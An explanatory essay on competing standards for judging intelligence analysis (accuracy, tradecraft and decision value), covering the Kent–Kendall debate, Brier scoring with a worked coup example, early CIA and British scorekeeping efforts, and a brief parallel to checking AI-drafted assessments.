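# Competing standards for judging intelligence analysis: accuracy, tradecraft and decision value

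## Why the quality of intelligence analysis is hard to judge

Intelligence analysis turns information about foreign governments, armed groups and other possible threats into judgments that officials can use. The information comes from agents, satellites and intercepted messages, as well as foreign newspapers and websites. In *ai and expertise*, an article for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin says that decision-makers delegate their "senses and sense-making" because they cannot sit in on another country's cabinet meetings or inspect its missiles themselves.

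Intelligence analysts call the official or commander they write for a "customer." Customers who make policy are also called policymakers. What customers receive varies widely. The US president gets the President's Daily Brief, with a briefer to take questions, while a diplomat might get a short memorandum on a single point.

Some of what customers read is plain fact, but the passages they care about most usually are not. Sherman Kent chaired the Board of National Estimates, a panel of senior US analysts, from 1952 to 1967. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, he imagined an officer briefing from a map. The officer points to a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is a fact because a reconnaissance camera recorded it. He then says it is almost certainly a military airfield. That question has a definite answer, but he does not know it. Kent reckoned that the parked military aircraft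 and the layout of the support buildings take him about 90 percent of the way. Finally, the officer says the owners will probably lengthen the runways sooner or later. There may be nothing to know yet, because the owners may not have decided.

An estimate is an intelligence judgment made under uncertainty, either about the future, such as whether a country will lengthen an airfield's runways, or about a hidden present fact, such as whether the airfield is military. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) use the word in this broad sense in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. One of their examples is the 2007 US judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program. Iran had either halted the program by then or not, but the agencies could not prove that it had. The transcript of an intercepted phone call is not an estimate, but any uncertain conclusion that an analyst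 draws from it is.

The Iran judgment appeared in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the US intelligence agencies' joint written judgment on a major question. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 guide for members of Congress, describes how an NIE is produced. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside experts under the Director of National Intelligence, oversees the work. One or more analysts write a draft, senior officials from all the agencies review it, often at length, and the heads of the relevant agencies then consider it with the Director. Agencies that disagree may add their own view in the text or a footnote. The finished document goes to the president, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees.

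### Why ordinary quality control fails

Intelligence services can seldom check their judgments as quickly as a weather service, which knows within a day whether its forecast of rain was right. In *Is U.S. Intelligence Analysis as Good as It Gets?*, Lowenthal and Marks (2015), both former CIA officials, point out that for much of what analysts write every day, nobody may know for years whether it was correct.

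Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes an early attempt to answer that question. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for the government, reviewed 36 of its own assessments of Communist intentions since 1947. It classed 25 as "proved correct", three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". A judgment could keep that last label for a very long time. In 1950 the committee had wanted a date by which the Soviet Union would feel ready to risk a major war. In the resulting assessment, it judged war unlikely before 1952 but gave no date after which war would be likely, so the assessment could have applied for the rest of the Cold War. The reviewers admitted that the committee had sometimes drafted "somewhat equivocally". They also noticed that it had completely missed the Berlin Blockade of 1948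 and the North Korean attack of 1950, failures that a tally of analysts' judgments leaves out.

Some outcomes never come to light. Suppose analysts judge that a foreign leader plans to break a treaty, and the treaty holds. The leader may have dropped the plan or never had one. Finding out which would take the same kind of spying as the original question did, and Riehle notes that such feedback can be as hard to collect as the initial evidence.

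A warning can also prevent the event it warns of. Riehle reports that General Martin Herem, soon after taking command of Estonia's defense forces in 2018, told his intelligence chief that failure was part of the job description. If intelligence warns of war, the army mobilizes. If no war follows, critics will blame intelligence for a false alarm, even if the mobilization deterred the enemy.

Secrecy makes these problems worse. Foreign governments hide evidence from the analyst, and the analyst's own government hides the analysis from nearly everyone who might find its mistakes. A historian who publishes a weak argument can expect other historians to attack it, but the Congressional Research Service reports that some observers think intelligence estimates on broad topics, such as the future of China, suffer from a lack of such scrutiny. Secrecy also skews what the public sees. Friedman and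 Zeckhauser observe that Congress is most likely to hold oversight hearings when intelligence fails, as it did after the Arab uprisings of 2011. Successes tend to be hard to distinguish from the policies they helped. An agency's famous cases are therefore a badly biased sample of its work.

Even when everyone knows an analysis is correct, it may be impossible to say whether it did any good, because customers are also influenced by other reports, allies, domestic politics and their own long experience. Riehle, who spent more than 30 years as a US counterintelligence analyst, recalls sending a customer a report and, a few days later, seeing an operation directly in line with what he had written. The customer gave no feedback, so he will never know whether the report contributed to the operation.

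An estimate agreed by a group is also hard to mark right or wrong if its members understood the wording differently, because a grader must first decide whose estimate to judge. In March 1951 an NIE described an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's satellite states as "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. One had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest were somewhere in between.

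Committee drafting can make intelligence analysis hard to judge. John McLaughlin, a deputy director of central intelligence who ran the estimates process, complained to the 9/11 Commission that negotiation between agencies waters judgments down. A grader may then find little in the text that events could contradict. Even if someone could compute a score for a whole National Intelligence Estimate, it would be of little help in deciding which of its many contributors to trust next time.

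### Three standards and their proxies

Riehle, building on a 2012 article by the intelligence scholar Stephen Marrin, sorts agencies' attempts to judge analysis into three kinds, which correspond to three standards. Under the accuracy standard, an analysis is good if its stated judgments or probabilities match what turned out to be true. Under the tradecraft standard, it is good if the analyst used sound methods to produce and argue it, such as describing the sources, stating the uncertainty and weighing alternatives. A US directive lists nine such requirements. Under the decision value standard, an analysis is good if the customer can expect a better result from deciding with it than without it.

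Riehle describes decision value more loosely, asking whether the product "made a difference" with a decision-maker. This tests for influence, which can be harmful. Two cases from late 1990 show how much these things can differ.

In October 1990, a National Intelligence Estimate forecast that Yugoslavia's federal system would be gone within a year and that severe ethnic conflict would follow. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence in June 1991, and the violence followed. Riehle judges that the estimate was well written and would have scored well against most of today's tradecraft standards, but it had little impact on US policy. Senior officials were busy with the Soviet Union, and two of them already considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia. According to the estimate, the United States and its allies could also do little to preserve Yugoslav unity. If that was true, the estimate might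 have had little decision value even for an attentive reader.

Inaccurate assessments from about the same time had more influence than the accurate estimate, which changed very little. These assessments predicted that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. According to an account quoted by the Congressional Research Service, several senators, including the chairmen of the intelligence and armed services committees, voted against authorizing the war largely because of them. The ground war was over in days, with relatively few American casualties. A former staffer blamed the senators' lack of information about US forces, including the use of stealth aircraft.

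Riehle concludes that none of the three evaluation methods is foolproof. Scholars also disagree about which standard is best, and their disagreement stems from an older one about the purpose of analysis.

Intelligence analysis is hard to judge partly because agencies rarely observe any of these qualities directly. They rely on proxies, which are measurable things used in place of the qualities people care about. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so makes questions count toward the grade. The students then ask more questions, including some that get in the way of learning, so asking questions is no longer as good a sign of learning as it was before the teacher rewarded it.

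Manheim also describes a problem that arises before anyone games the measure. Sometimes the outcome comes too late to measure, so evaluators rely on intermediate results whose connection to the goal they do not understand well. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives a similar example from science. A journal would ideally know whether a study will replicate before accepting it, but it must decide before that information exists.

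An agency that has to train and promote analysts this year can grade their tradecraft within weeks of publication. It can also ask customers how useful they found a report, as a proxy for decision value. But these measures may not track what the agency wants. Friedman and Zeckhauser think it reasonable to assume that better tradecraft leads to more accurate estimates, but they also think it perfectly plausible that analysts could show excellent tradecraft and still get things wrong. When they wrote, US agencies had never set up a system for measuring the accuracy of their published estimates as a whole.

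### A coup in Country X

Suppose an analyst estimates a 70% chance of a coup in Country X within the next six months. Under comparable circumstances, coups have occurred in 20% of six-month periods. An official who reads the report must decide whether to evacuate the embassy.

This is an easy case as intelligence goes. The estimate comes with a number and a deadline, and a coup is hard to hide.

If the coup comes in the fourth month, the report does well on accuracy, since 70% was closer to the truth than the usual 20%. If six months pass without a coup, the report looks like a failure, even though the analyst also gave a 30% chance of that outcome. If the odds were right, about three in ten such reports will end this way. A grader can't tell from one quiet half-year whether the analyst was bad or unlucky, and needs many estimates and a formula for scoring them. Even then, the plotters may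 have seen the embassy emptying, guessed that they had been found out, and called off the coup.

A tradecraft grader judges how an analyst reached a conclusion, so the grade doesn't have to wait for the outcome. Suppose a report gives a 70% chance of a coup within six months. If it rests on three independent sources, mentions that one of them holds a grudge against the president, and explains why the troop movements near the capital are probably not the annual exercise, it passes whether or not the coup happens. If the analyst had only one anonymous tip and a hunch, and chose 70% because it sounded about right, the report fails even if tanks surround the palace the next morning. One objection to accuracy scores, recorded by the nonprofit research organization MITRE, is that excellent analyses can produce inaccurate forecasts and poor analyses can produce accurate ones.

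Decision value depends on the official as much as on the report. If a report raises the estimated chance of a coup from 20% to 70%, one official may evacuate an embassy that would otherwise have stayed open, possibly saving the lives of the staff. Another official might leave only when a coup is nearly certain and would stay at either estimate, so the same report would have no value for this decision. It would also have no value if the evacuation had already been ordered because of an epidemic. If the official does evacuate and no coup follows, the evacuation will look like a waste of money, although it may well have been the right choice given the odds.

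### The same problem with AI

The adoption of AI gives intelligence services a further reason to care about this. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that it cannot wait for a risk-free approach to new technology. *Software-Defined Intelligence*, by Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues that generative AI is adding to the pressure for radical change in how agencies produce intelligence, and that agencies risk becoming obsolete if they don't change. If an AI system drafts the report on Country X, the official is still badly placed to check it, and the analyst who forwards the draft may now be unable to check it either.

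Some of what AI systems produce can be checked directly. Programs can be run against tests, and proof-checking software can verify mathematical proofs. But users face the same difficulty as an official reading an intelligence assessment when an AI system forecasts the next decade, interprets a foreign leader's intentions, or makes a recommendation based on more documents than any person could read. They can examine the system's record on questions that have since been settled, the reasoning it presents, or whether people who rely on it make better decisions than people who do not. Intelligence services have tried versions of all three methods on human analysts, and began checking accuracy and influence in the 1950s.

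## What intelligence is for: Sherman Kent against Willmoore Kendall

The disagreement over the purpose of analysis goes back to 1949, when Sherman Kent published *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* and the political scientist Willmoore Kendall attacked it in the journal *World Politics*. Kent thought analysts should give officials reliable knowledge of the outside world and leave policy to them, while Kendall thought analysts should help political leaders shape events.

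Kent was a Yale historian who had spent the war in the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the US wartime intelligence agency. *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* (Davis, 1992) describes how the branch then moved to the State Department, which scattered its researchers among the offices that made policy for each region. Kent resigned in protest in 1946 and began writing his book.

### Kent's compromise

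Kent believed that analysts could stand too far from policymakers or too close to them, and in 1949 he considered distance the greater danger. CIA's *The Content of Intelligence*, a training abridgement of his book, includes his example of an officer who had to unload fighter aircraft at Algiers during the war. The officer had detailed information about the port but was not sure how wide the streets were between the docks and the airfield, so he took the wings off the planes before shipping them. At least one route turned out to be easily wide enough. The analysts' facts were correct, but they failed him because they had not foreseen what he would need to do.

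Kent's remedy, which he called guidance, was for officials to tell analysts what they are planning and what they need to know. Without it, he wrote, analysts guess which countries to watch, hand in studies too late and eventually stop caring. Secrecy makes guidance harder to get. A planner who wants one fact about Java may ask for everything about Java to hide his intentions, and the analysts may then leave out that fact.

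Analysts who work inside a policy office get plenty of guidance, but Kent thought the drawbacks were too great. Their bosses give them odd jobs and leave them no time for long studies. Good management might fix that, but he saw no such fix for a deeper problem. Almost any group that has to get something done, he argued, soon settles on a course of action, often before it has many of the relevant facts, and then defends it. Analysts who answer to that group will sometimes end up defending that course too.

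He therefore recommended keeping analysts in a separate organization while using every available means to acquaint them with the officials they served. The analysts would point out "the stubborn fact" that officials might be neglecting. If asked, they could also compare alternative policies, but not recommend one.

### Kendall's objections

Kendall had spent about a year running Latin American analysis at the CIA and its immediate predecessor before he, too, took a post at Yale. In his review, *The Function of Intelligence* (1949), he praised Kent for describing the field well enough that the public could begin to debate how intelligence should relate to policy in a democracy. He agreed with Kent on little beyond analysts' need for guidance.

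Kendall's main criticism was that Kent, like the intelligence chiefs of the day, had a "compulsive preoccupation with prediction". In a passage that Davis quotes, Kendall complained that they treated the course of events as "a tape all printed up inside a machine", which analysts had only to read out to the planners. He wanted analysts to look for places where the United States could change that course. In a footnote to his review, he contrasted an "absolute" prediction, such as that General de Gaulle will come to power in six months, with a "contingent" one. The contingent prediction would list the factors that will decide whether and when de Gaulle comes to power, and explain how outsiders could influence them.

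Analysts cannot make contingent predictions if they ignore their own country. Kendall mocked a system in which research had to stop at the three-mile limit, the edge of US territorial waters, even when the subject extended into the United States. He said reports written this way considered only the US policy already in force. This criticism was a little unfair to Kent, who allowed analysts to compare alternative policies, though only at an official's request.

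Kendall also thought Kent's historical method buried analysts in documents, and he would have hired many analysts for their training in social science theory. He wanted them to write for elected leaders, whom he called "politically responsible laymen", rather than serve as research assistants to career policy planners.

Davis, who later worked under Kent, found too little evidence to say that the two men had a real debate in the 1940s. Kent had thanked Kendall in his preface for reading the manuscript, but he never addressed Kendall's criticisms in his later writing on intelligence. He kept a torn-out copy of the review, on which he mocked Kendall's claim to experience as an intelligence "official".

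### From purpose to standard

Kent's and Kendall's premises each lead to a way of judging analysis. Kent believed that officials decide better when they know what the outside world is like, and that people committed to a policy are bad at finding out, so someone without that commitment should do it. The natural test of the resulting analysis is whether it is accurate and whether the analyst was free to report it, although Kent later had trouble computing a "batting average" for his office.

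Kendall started from the premise that events abroad depend partly on what the United States does, so its leaders need to know which events they can influence and how. On this view, an analysis is good to the extent that it helps leaders achieve their aims, and a correct forecast they can't act on has little value.

Kent, like Kendall, thought analysis existed to improve policy. He wrote that analysts produce knowledge only so that someone can act on it, and that knowledge nobody can apply to a problem is useless. The two men disagreed about whether analysts best improve policy by describing the world and leaving the choices to others.

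A report can do well by one standard and badly by the other. Suppose the analyst who estimated a 70% chance of a coup in Country X adds that the plot depends on one general, who would back out if Washington threatened to stop selling him spare parts for his aircraft. Officials make the threat, and no coup takes place. The report was excellent by Kendall's standard, but the 70% now looks too high. The analyst could have given separate odds for a coup with and without the threat, but only the forecast for the choice officials made could be checked against what happened. A smaller share of an analysis can be checked for accuracy when more of it deals with what a government could do.

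### What distance did for analysts

Kent's separate office did bring some of the benefits he expected. *Beacon and Warning* (2018), a study of his career, credits his insistence on disinterested analysis with giving the office a degree of independence from Washington politics. Davis sees other advantages in keeping analysts separate from policymakers. They have time to study subjects that suddenly become important, such as ethnic groups in the Soviet Union. Officials who disagree with one another can all use their work, and Congress is more likely to trust it.

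But analysts in a separate organization can still take sides. Kent admitted that supposedly impartial analysts had fought over aid to China and over whether to favor Tito or Mihailović, the rival resistance leaders in wartime Yugoslavia. He used this to argue that analysts would do even worse under policymakers' control, but it is also evidence that separation leaves much of their bias in place.

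The best-known failure of Kent's office is harder to interpret. In September 1962 it judged that the Soviet Union was highly unlikely to put offensive missiles in Cuba, and a month later US photographs showed them there. In *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?*, Brown (2020) blames the analysts' distance from policy, arguing that they did not know how far the United States had provoked the Soviet leader by placing missiles in Turkey.

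However, people much closer to policy had made the same mistake. Kent later asked four of the president's most important advisers on the Soviet Union, all serving or former ambassadors, what they had thought at the time. According to Davis (2003), in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, all four said they had believed the estimate. Working closely with these men would probably not have helped the analysts. The CIA's director, John McCone, suspected that missiles were coming, but his only reason was intuition.

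The history suggests that distance from policymakers may have made analysis irrelevant, but several things changed at once. In the 1950s President Eisenhower held regular National Security Council meetings, and the estimates went into the briefing books, so his officials had reason to read them. Kennedy worked more informally, and analysts often delivered their work too late. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, disliked the CIA's analysts and tended to bypass them. The CIA had meanwhile moved from central Washington to suburban Virginia, and Davis thinks its analysts had become self-satisfied.

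Ard (2026), in a review of *The Intelligence Intellectuals*, Peter Grace's history of the CIA's early analysts, cites a similar verdict from Robert Hutchings, a former chair of the National Intelligence Council. Hutchings thought that Kent's system grew too detached and that policymakers lost confidence in it. Yet the same system had readers under Eisenhower, apparently because an orderly policy process made up for much of the analysts' detachment. Analysts could not control whether an administration had such a process.

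### Kent's later views

As head of the estimates office, Kent came to care more about independence and less about guidance. In a draft memoir he seemed proud of never having bothered to learn where key policymakers stood on the subject of an estimate. He warned a colleague that analysts who "go downtown" would end up serving power rather than truth. Others at the CIA resisted this change, and one of his deputies, Chester Cooper, left for another post largely because of it.

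Kent gave his reasons in a 1969 article. He wrote that analysts want to know everything, to be believed and to have a good influence on policy. If they put influence first, officials may come to regard them as "just another policy voice" and ignore them. If they concentrate on knowledge and credibility, influence may follow without their seeking it. If he was right, accuracy and usefulness would conflict much less, because a good record would earn the trust that gets analysis used. However, the 1990 estimate on Yugoslavia was accurate and well argued but had little effect.

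In lectures to analysts in the early 1970s, after he had retired, Kent argued that warnings often failed because analysts and officials were too far apart. "Warning is like love," he told them, "it takes two to make it." By his definition, a warning is incomplete until an official has heard it, believed it and acted on it, if only by calling colleagues to a meeting. Analysts dread missing something important, so they warn too often. Officials know this and discount what they hear. Kent's main remedy was for the two groups to talk more. His definition implies that a correct warning has failed if nobody heeds it, which is surprisingly close to Kendall's view.

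Kent worried that analysts and officials thought too much alike when analysts had to judge an adversary's intentions. When an estimate is new, everyone knows that odds of three to one leave a one-in-four chance of being wrong. Officials soon forget the odds and treat the judgment as settled, and without fresh evidence the analysts do too. Keeping analysts in a separate organization does not stop the two groups from holding the same opinion from the start, as happened with Cuba, which Kent thought was the worst case.

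### Opportunity analysis

Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986, raised some of the same concerns as Kendall. He had served on the National Security Council staff and seen how little use officials made of the CIA's work. He complained that the agency's analysts understood how foreign governments worked but not how Washington did. He thought each assessment should at least spell out what its main judgments implied for US policy, and preferably point to an opportunity or a threat facing the officials who read it.

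Many analysts resisted. Davis was then teaching a course for experienced CIA analysts, and his students regularly cited Kent against Gates. They were thinking of Kent's views in the 1960s, but in 1949 he had insisted, much as Gates did, that analysts could not serve officials without knowing what was on their minds.

Douglas MacEachin, who ran CIA analysis from 1993 to 1995, compared the analyst to a football scout. The scout's job is not to predict the score. He studies the opponent's strengths and weaknesses so that the coach can plan how to win. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, connects this comparison with "opportunity analysis", which shows officials where US policy could have leverage. Its advocates wanted analysts to identify:

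- ways to advance US interests, from diplomacy to covert action
- the vulnerabilities of foreign leaders and movements
- factors the United States could influence
- the likely effects of particular US actions on a foreign society

This is close to what Kendall meant by contingent prediction. In Country X, it would lead the analyst to the general and his spare parts.

Davis helped teach workshops on the method in 1993 and 1994, and he collected policymakers' complaints about the older kind of product. One official had been spending more than 60 hours a week on a negotiation when the CIA sent him an article recounting the week's events. "I am the story," he said, and asked for something he did not already know. Such complaints are good evidence that analysts were misjudging their readers, but weaker evidence that opportunity analysis led to better decisions.

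By 1996 several outside panels also thought that distance was doing more harm than closeness. A Council on Foreign Relations task force called irrelevance arguably a bigger problem than politicization, the bending of analysis to suit a policy or political interest. A commission chaired by the former defense secretary Harold Brown reached a similar conclusion. It found that senior officials who had a personal briefer, or a CIA analyst on their staff, were generally satisfied, while many lower-ranking officials felt badly served. The panels offered the opinions of experienced people, but those opinions were not entirely independent. The task force shared prominent members with another panel that called for closer ties, and the Brown Commission endorsed a remark by Davis, one of its witnesses, that an analyst in no danger of being politicized is probably not doing the job.

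Davis had already answered the fear of capture in *Facts, Findings, Forecasts, and Fortune-telling* (1995). He wrote that a paper fails if it is objective but adds little to policymaking, or if officials admire it but its evidence is weak. He thought that strict rules of evidence and argument were the only realistic protection against politicization, and that keeping analysts away from policy would not work. He also expected officials to value honesty because they want their policies to succeed. One former official told him that policymakers are like surgeons, who "don't last long" if they ignore what they see when they cut.

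This is only partly reassuring. In the same article, Davis noted that senior officials spend at least as much time trying to gain leverage over their colleagues in Washington as on problems overseas. An official who mainly needs to win an argument there may find slanted analysis very helpful. Davis also acknowledged that analysts and their managers had sometimes given in to bullying.

Brown is more optimistic. He argues that politicization mostly happens when officials pick intelligence to support a decision they have already made, so involving analysts from the beginning could reduce it. That might well stop some cherry-picking, but it does not address Kent's original worry that people who help choose a policy become attached to it.

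### Mattis and the case for the user

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons, US agencies worked hard to improve analysts' tradecraft. Mattis (2016), in *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis*, argues that this was largely a distraction, because what matters about intelligence is the people who use it to make decisions. He suggests that agencies work on method because they can do so without changing anything outside the agency. Once they meet basic standards, further improvement brings much less benefit.

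Mattis thinks senior policymakers have good reasons to discount analysts' judgments. Policymakers often know the foreign leaders personally, while the analyst may be an anonymous junior official in their mid-20s. Since the 1980s, about half of the CIA's analysts have had less than five years' experience. Mattis also quotes a rule that Colin Powell, then secretary of state, described to the Senate in 2004. Powell held his intelligence officers accountable for what they told him was fact, but not for their view of what was most likely to happen, because deciding whether to act on that view was his job. A customer like Powell would apply the accuracy standard to analysts' statements of fact, but not to the forecasts that Kent's office had been set up to produce.

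Mattis sides with the user, as Kendall did, but while Kendall wanted more theory and fewer documents, Mattis puts reliable data first and treats analysis as what agencies fall back on when they have failed to collect the facts. He also wants analysts to have deep knowledge of particular countries, which general-purpose techniques cannot supply.

Mattis's most direct evidence comes from the Obama administration. He writes that analysts' methods had never been better by the technical measures then in use, yet the administration seemed to ignore their work on several major issues and later blamed the agencies for inadequate support. If he is right, better methods do not by themselves make analysis more useful. But the same example makes it harder to judge analysts by how much they help. Mattis puts much weight on how well presidents run their policy process, and an agency judged on its usefulness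 would be rated lower if the White House were disorderly.

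## Accuracy: what it means for an estimate to be right

Much of the appeal of the accuracy standard is that a grader needs to know only what the analysts wrote and what turned out to be true. An accurate estimate is still accurate if the president never reads it, even though ignoring good analysis can make it useless.

An estimate is easy to check against the facts when analysts state something flatly, such as that an airfield is military. But most estimates give odds, in words or numbers, and a 70% chance of a coup is compatible with a coup happening or not happening. Graders therefore look at many estimates together and check their calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the events that an analyst gives a 70% chance should happen. Discrimination is the analyst's ability to give higher probabilities to events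 that happen than to events that do not.

An analyst can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely cases from unlikely ones. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine someone who must estimate the chance that each name on a random list belongs to a woman. If half the people are women, answering 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but useless, since almost anyone can give better estimates for names like "John" and "Elizabeth".

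### The Brier score

The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. For each forecast, the grader subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. An analyst who gives a 70% chance of a coup scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the coup happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

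Under circumstances like Country X's, coups occur in 20% of six-month periods. A service that knew nothing else could say 20% every time, and it would be perfectly calibrated, with an average score of 0.16. Now suppose that a better-informed service says 70% one time in five and 7.5% the rest of the time, and that it is also calibrated. Over 100 six-month periods, its record would look like this:

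| Stated chance | Periods | Coups | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 14 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49 = 4.20 |
| 7.5% | 80 | 6 | 6 × 0.8556 + 74 × 0.0056 = 5.55 |

The total is 9.75, so the average is 0.0975. Both services are perfectly calibrated, and the whole improvement from 0.16 comes from discrimination. Statisticians can show this by splitting the score into three parts:

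Brier score = base-rate score − discrimination + calibration error

The base-rate score, here 0.16, is what a forecaster gets for always stating the overall frequency. Discrimination is the average squared distance between the coup rate in each group of forecasts and the overall rate: 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.20)² + 0.8 × (0.075 − 0.20)² = 0.0625. Calibration error, here zero, is the average squared gap between the probability the service stated for each group and the coup rate in that group. If the service had said 95% where it should have said 70%, its calibration error would be 0.0125 and its score 0.11. That is worse than the 0.0975 it scored with no calibration error, but still much better than 0.16, so an overconfident service with good sources can beat a cautious one without them.

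The Brier score also rewards honesty. An analyst who believes that the chance of a coup is 70% can expect to score 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by saying 100%, where lower scores are better. Statisticians call a formula with this property a proper scoring rule.

A grader still can't tell from a single outcome whether 70% was right, because one outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Six months without a coup would be about 2.7 times as likely if the true chance was 20% as if it was 70%. That is some evidence against the analyst, but too little to justify firing anyone. If an analyst made ten independent forecasts of 70% and the odds were right, two or fewer coups would follow only about 0.2% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence against the forecasts.

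### Early attempts to keep score

The British reviewers of 1951 counted how many of the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments had proved correct. They found 25 correct, three incorrect and eight not yet proved incorrect. The committee's success rate was 69% if the eight are counted as failures, 89% if they are left out and 92% if they are counted as successes. None of these figures reflects the two major surprises that the committee had missed.

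The reviewers' explanation of the errors was probably more useful than their tally. All three wrong assessments concerned China. According to Riehle, the reviewers blamed a shortage of intercepted communications and admitted that "we do not yet understand the mind of the Communist Chinese leaders".

Kent's Office of National Estimates began its own "validity studies" in 1955. Reviewers usually returned to an estimate after six to twelve months and decided whether its judgments had held up, proved wrong or were still impossible to check. They completed nearly 150 studies by 1962, most of them favorable, but they had no agreed way to assess judgments stated as odds. A 1956 estimate gave a somewhat better than even chance of a settlement in Algeria within 12 months. When none came, the reviewers marked the judgment incorrect, although an event with a 55% chance fails to happen almost half the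 time. The lack of a settlement was therefore weak evidence that the estimate was poor. The reviewers may still have been right to fault it, since they also found that the analysts had misjudged how willing France was to face the situation.

Abbot Smith, Kent's deputy and later head of the office, reviewed the estimates on the Soviet Union from 1950 to 1957. He found that most judgments were sound, and that the worst errors came from analysts' resistance to the idea that the Soviet bloc would change. They missed the shift in Soviet policy after Stalin's death and the upheavals in Eastern Europe in 1956. Smith had also hoped to produce a score, but couldn't. The program lapsed around 1962, to Kent's relief.

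Smith (1969), in *On The Accuracy Of National Intelligence Estimates*, wrote that he had once thought he could count the right and wrong judgments and calculate a batting average, but "it proved to be impossible". There were at least 25,000 judgments to check, most of them so easy that even a 95% success rate would be nothing to boast about. Scoring only the important ones would require opinions about importance, so the result would no longer be objective. Numerical estimates were also hard to mark right or wrong. If analysts estimate that the Soviets will have 500 missiles and they turn out to have 510, the estimate is surely good enough, but Smith could not say how many more missiles would make it wrong.

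He also thought a document could mislead readers even if no sentence in it was false. By his account, the 1962 estimate on Cuba never stated outright that the Soviets would "probably" not install missiles there. It discussed the possibility at length, in labored prose, and readers came away believing the Soviets would not. Robert Kennedy later remembered the estimate as advice given "without reservation".

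### Objections and replies

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that most of these difficulties are theoretical problems that statisticians have already solved. They calculate that the number of judgments is manageable. Smith's 25,000 had accumulated over almost 20 years, so four people each checking one judgment a day could keep up, or five if they had weekends off. Other objections are harder to answer.

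**Vague wording.** The intelligence scholar Stephen Marrin argues that if CIA analysts had written that Iraq "probably" had weapons of mass destruction, nobody could have told whether they were right. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that a grader can collect all the judgments the analysts called probable and count how many were true. The 2007 estimate on Iran came with a scale of seven terms, from "remote" to "almost certain". Events called "very likely" should happen more often than those called "likely", and a grader can check this without converting the terms to numbers. A grader who wants a Brier score can assign each term the middle of its range, which makes "likely" about 65%. Lehner and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, instead asked several readers what probability they thought each forecast expressed, and averaged the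 answers. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, a MITRE paper, applies a method for vaguely worded forecasts to ten publicly available products, including the key judgments of two National Intelligence Estimates. The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated.

These methods deal with vague odds, but they do not help when the event is vague. Suppose an analyst had written that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would "likely be deposed from power soon", and he went into exile two years later. Reasonable graders could disagree about whether the forecast came true. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend that analysts give a date. They add that a statement too vague to check afterward was probably not much use to a policymaker beforehand. This is sensible advice for future estimates, but it does not make old ones easier to score.

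Readers may also interpret vague odds differently than the analysts intended, as happened with the 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia. Mandel and Irwin (2021) found in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that accuracy fell substantially if readers relied on their own interpretations of the analysts' verbal terms. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this meant the odds were not too good, but Kennedy thought they were favorable. Scoring the phrase by the general's meaning would credit the Joint Chiefs for a doubt they did not convey to Kennedy.

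Often nobody learns whether an estimate was right, as with the treaty that a foreign leader may or may not have planned to break. In the 1970s, US officials scored political forecasts for a year, and half of the forecast events were never resolved.

Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that some estimates, especially those about leaders' states of mind, can rarely be checked. They think agencies should measure what they can, much as baseball teams keep batting statistics even though fielding is harder to measure. They also suggest that graders who think it equally likely that an event did or did not happen could record the outcome as 0.5. This seems a bad way to judge analysts, because one who said 50% would get a perfect score, while one who correctly said 95% would do worse.

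A bigger problem is that the judgments a grader can check are not a fair sample of all judgments. Riehle borrows the intelligence scholar Gregory Treverton's distinction between puzzles, which have a definite answer that someone could find, and mysteries, which don't. A missile's range is a puzzle, while what a leader will do in a crisis is a mystery because he may not know himself. Events eventually settle some mysteries, such as whether a coup will happen, but they often don't show what anyone intended.

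Smith relied heavily on puzzles to defend his office. He thought that estimates had forecast every important new Soviet weapons system that appeared over 15 or 20 years, although often with the wrong dates. That record is impressive, even if he chose the list himself and did not count forecast weapons that never appeared. He had much less to show on politics, and conceded that no National Intelligence Estimate had forecast the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 or Czechoslovakia in 1968. An agency could forecast missiles very accurately without giving a policymaker any reason to trust its views on the leaders who controlled them.

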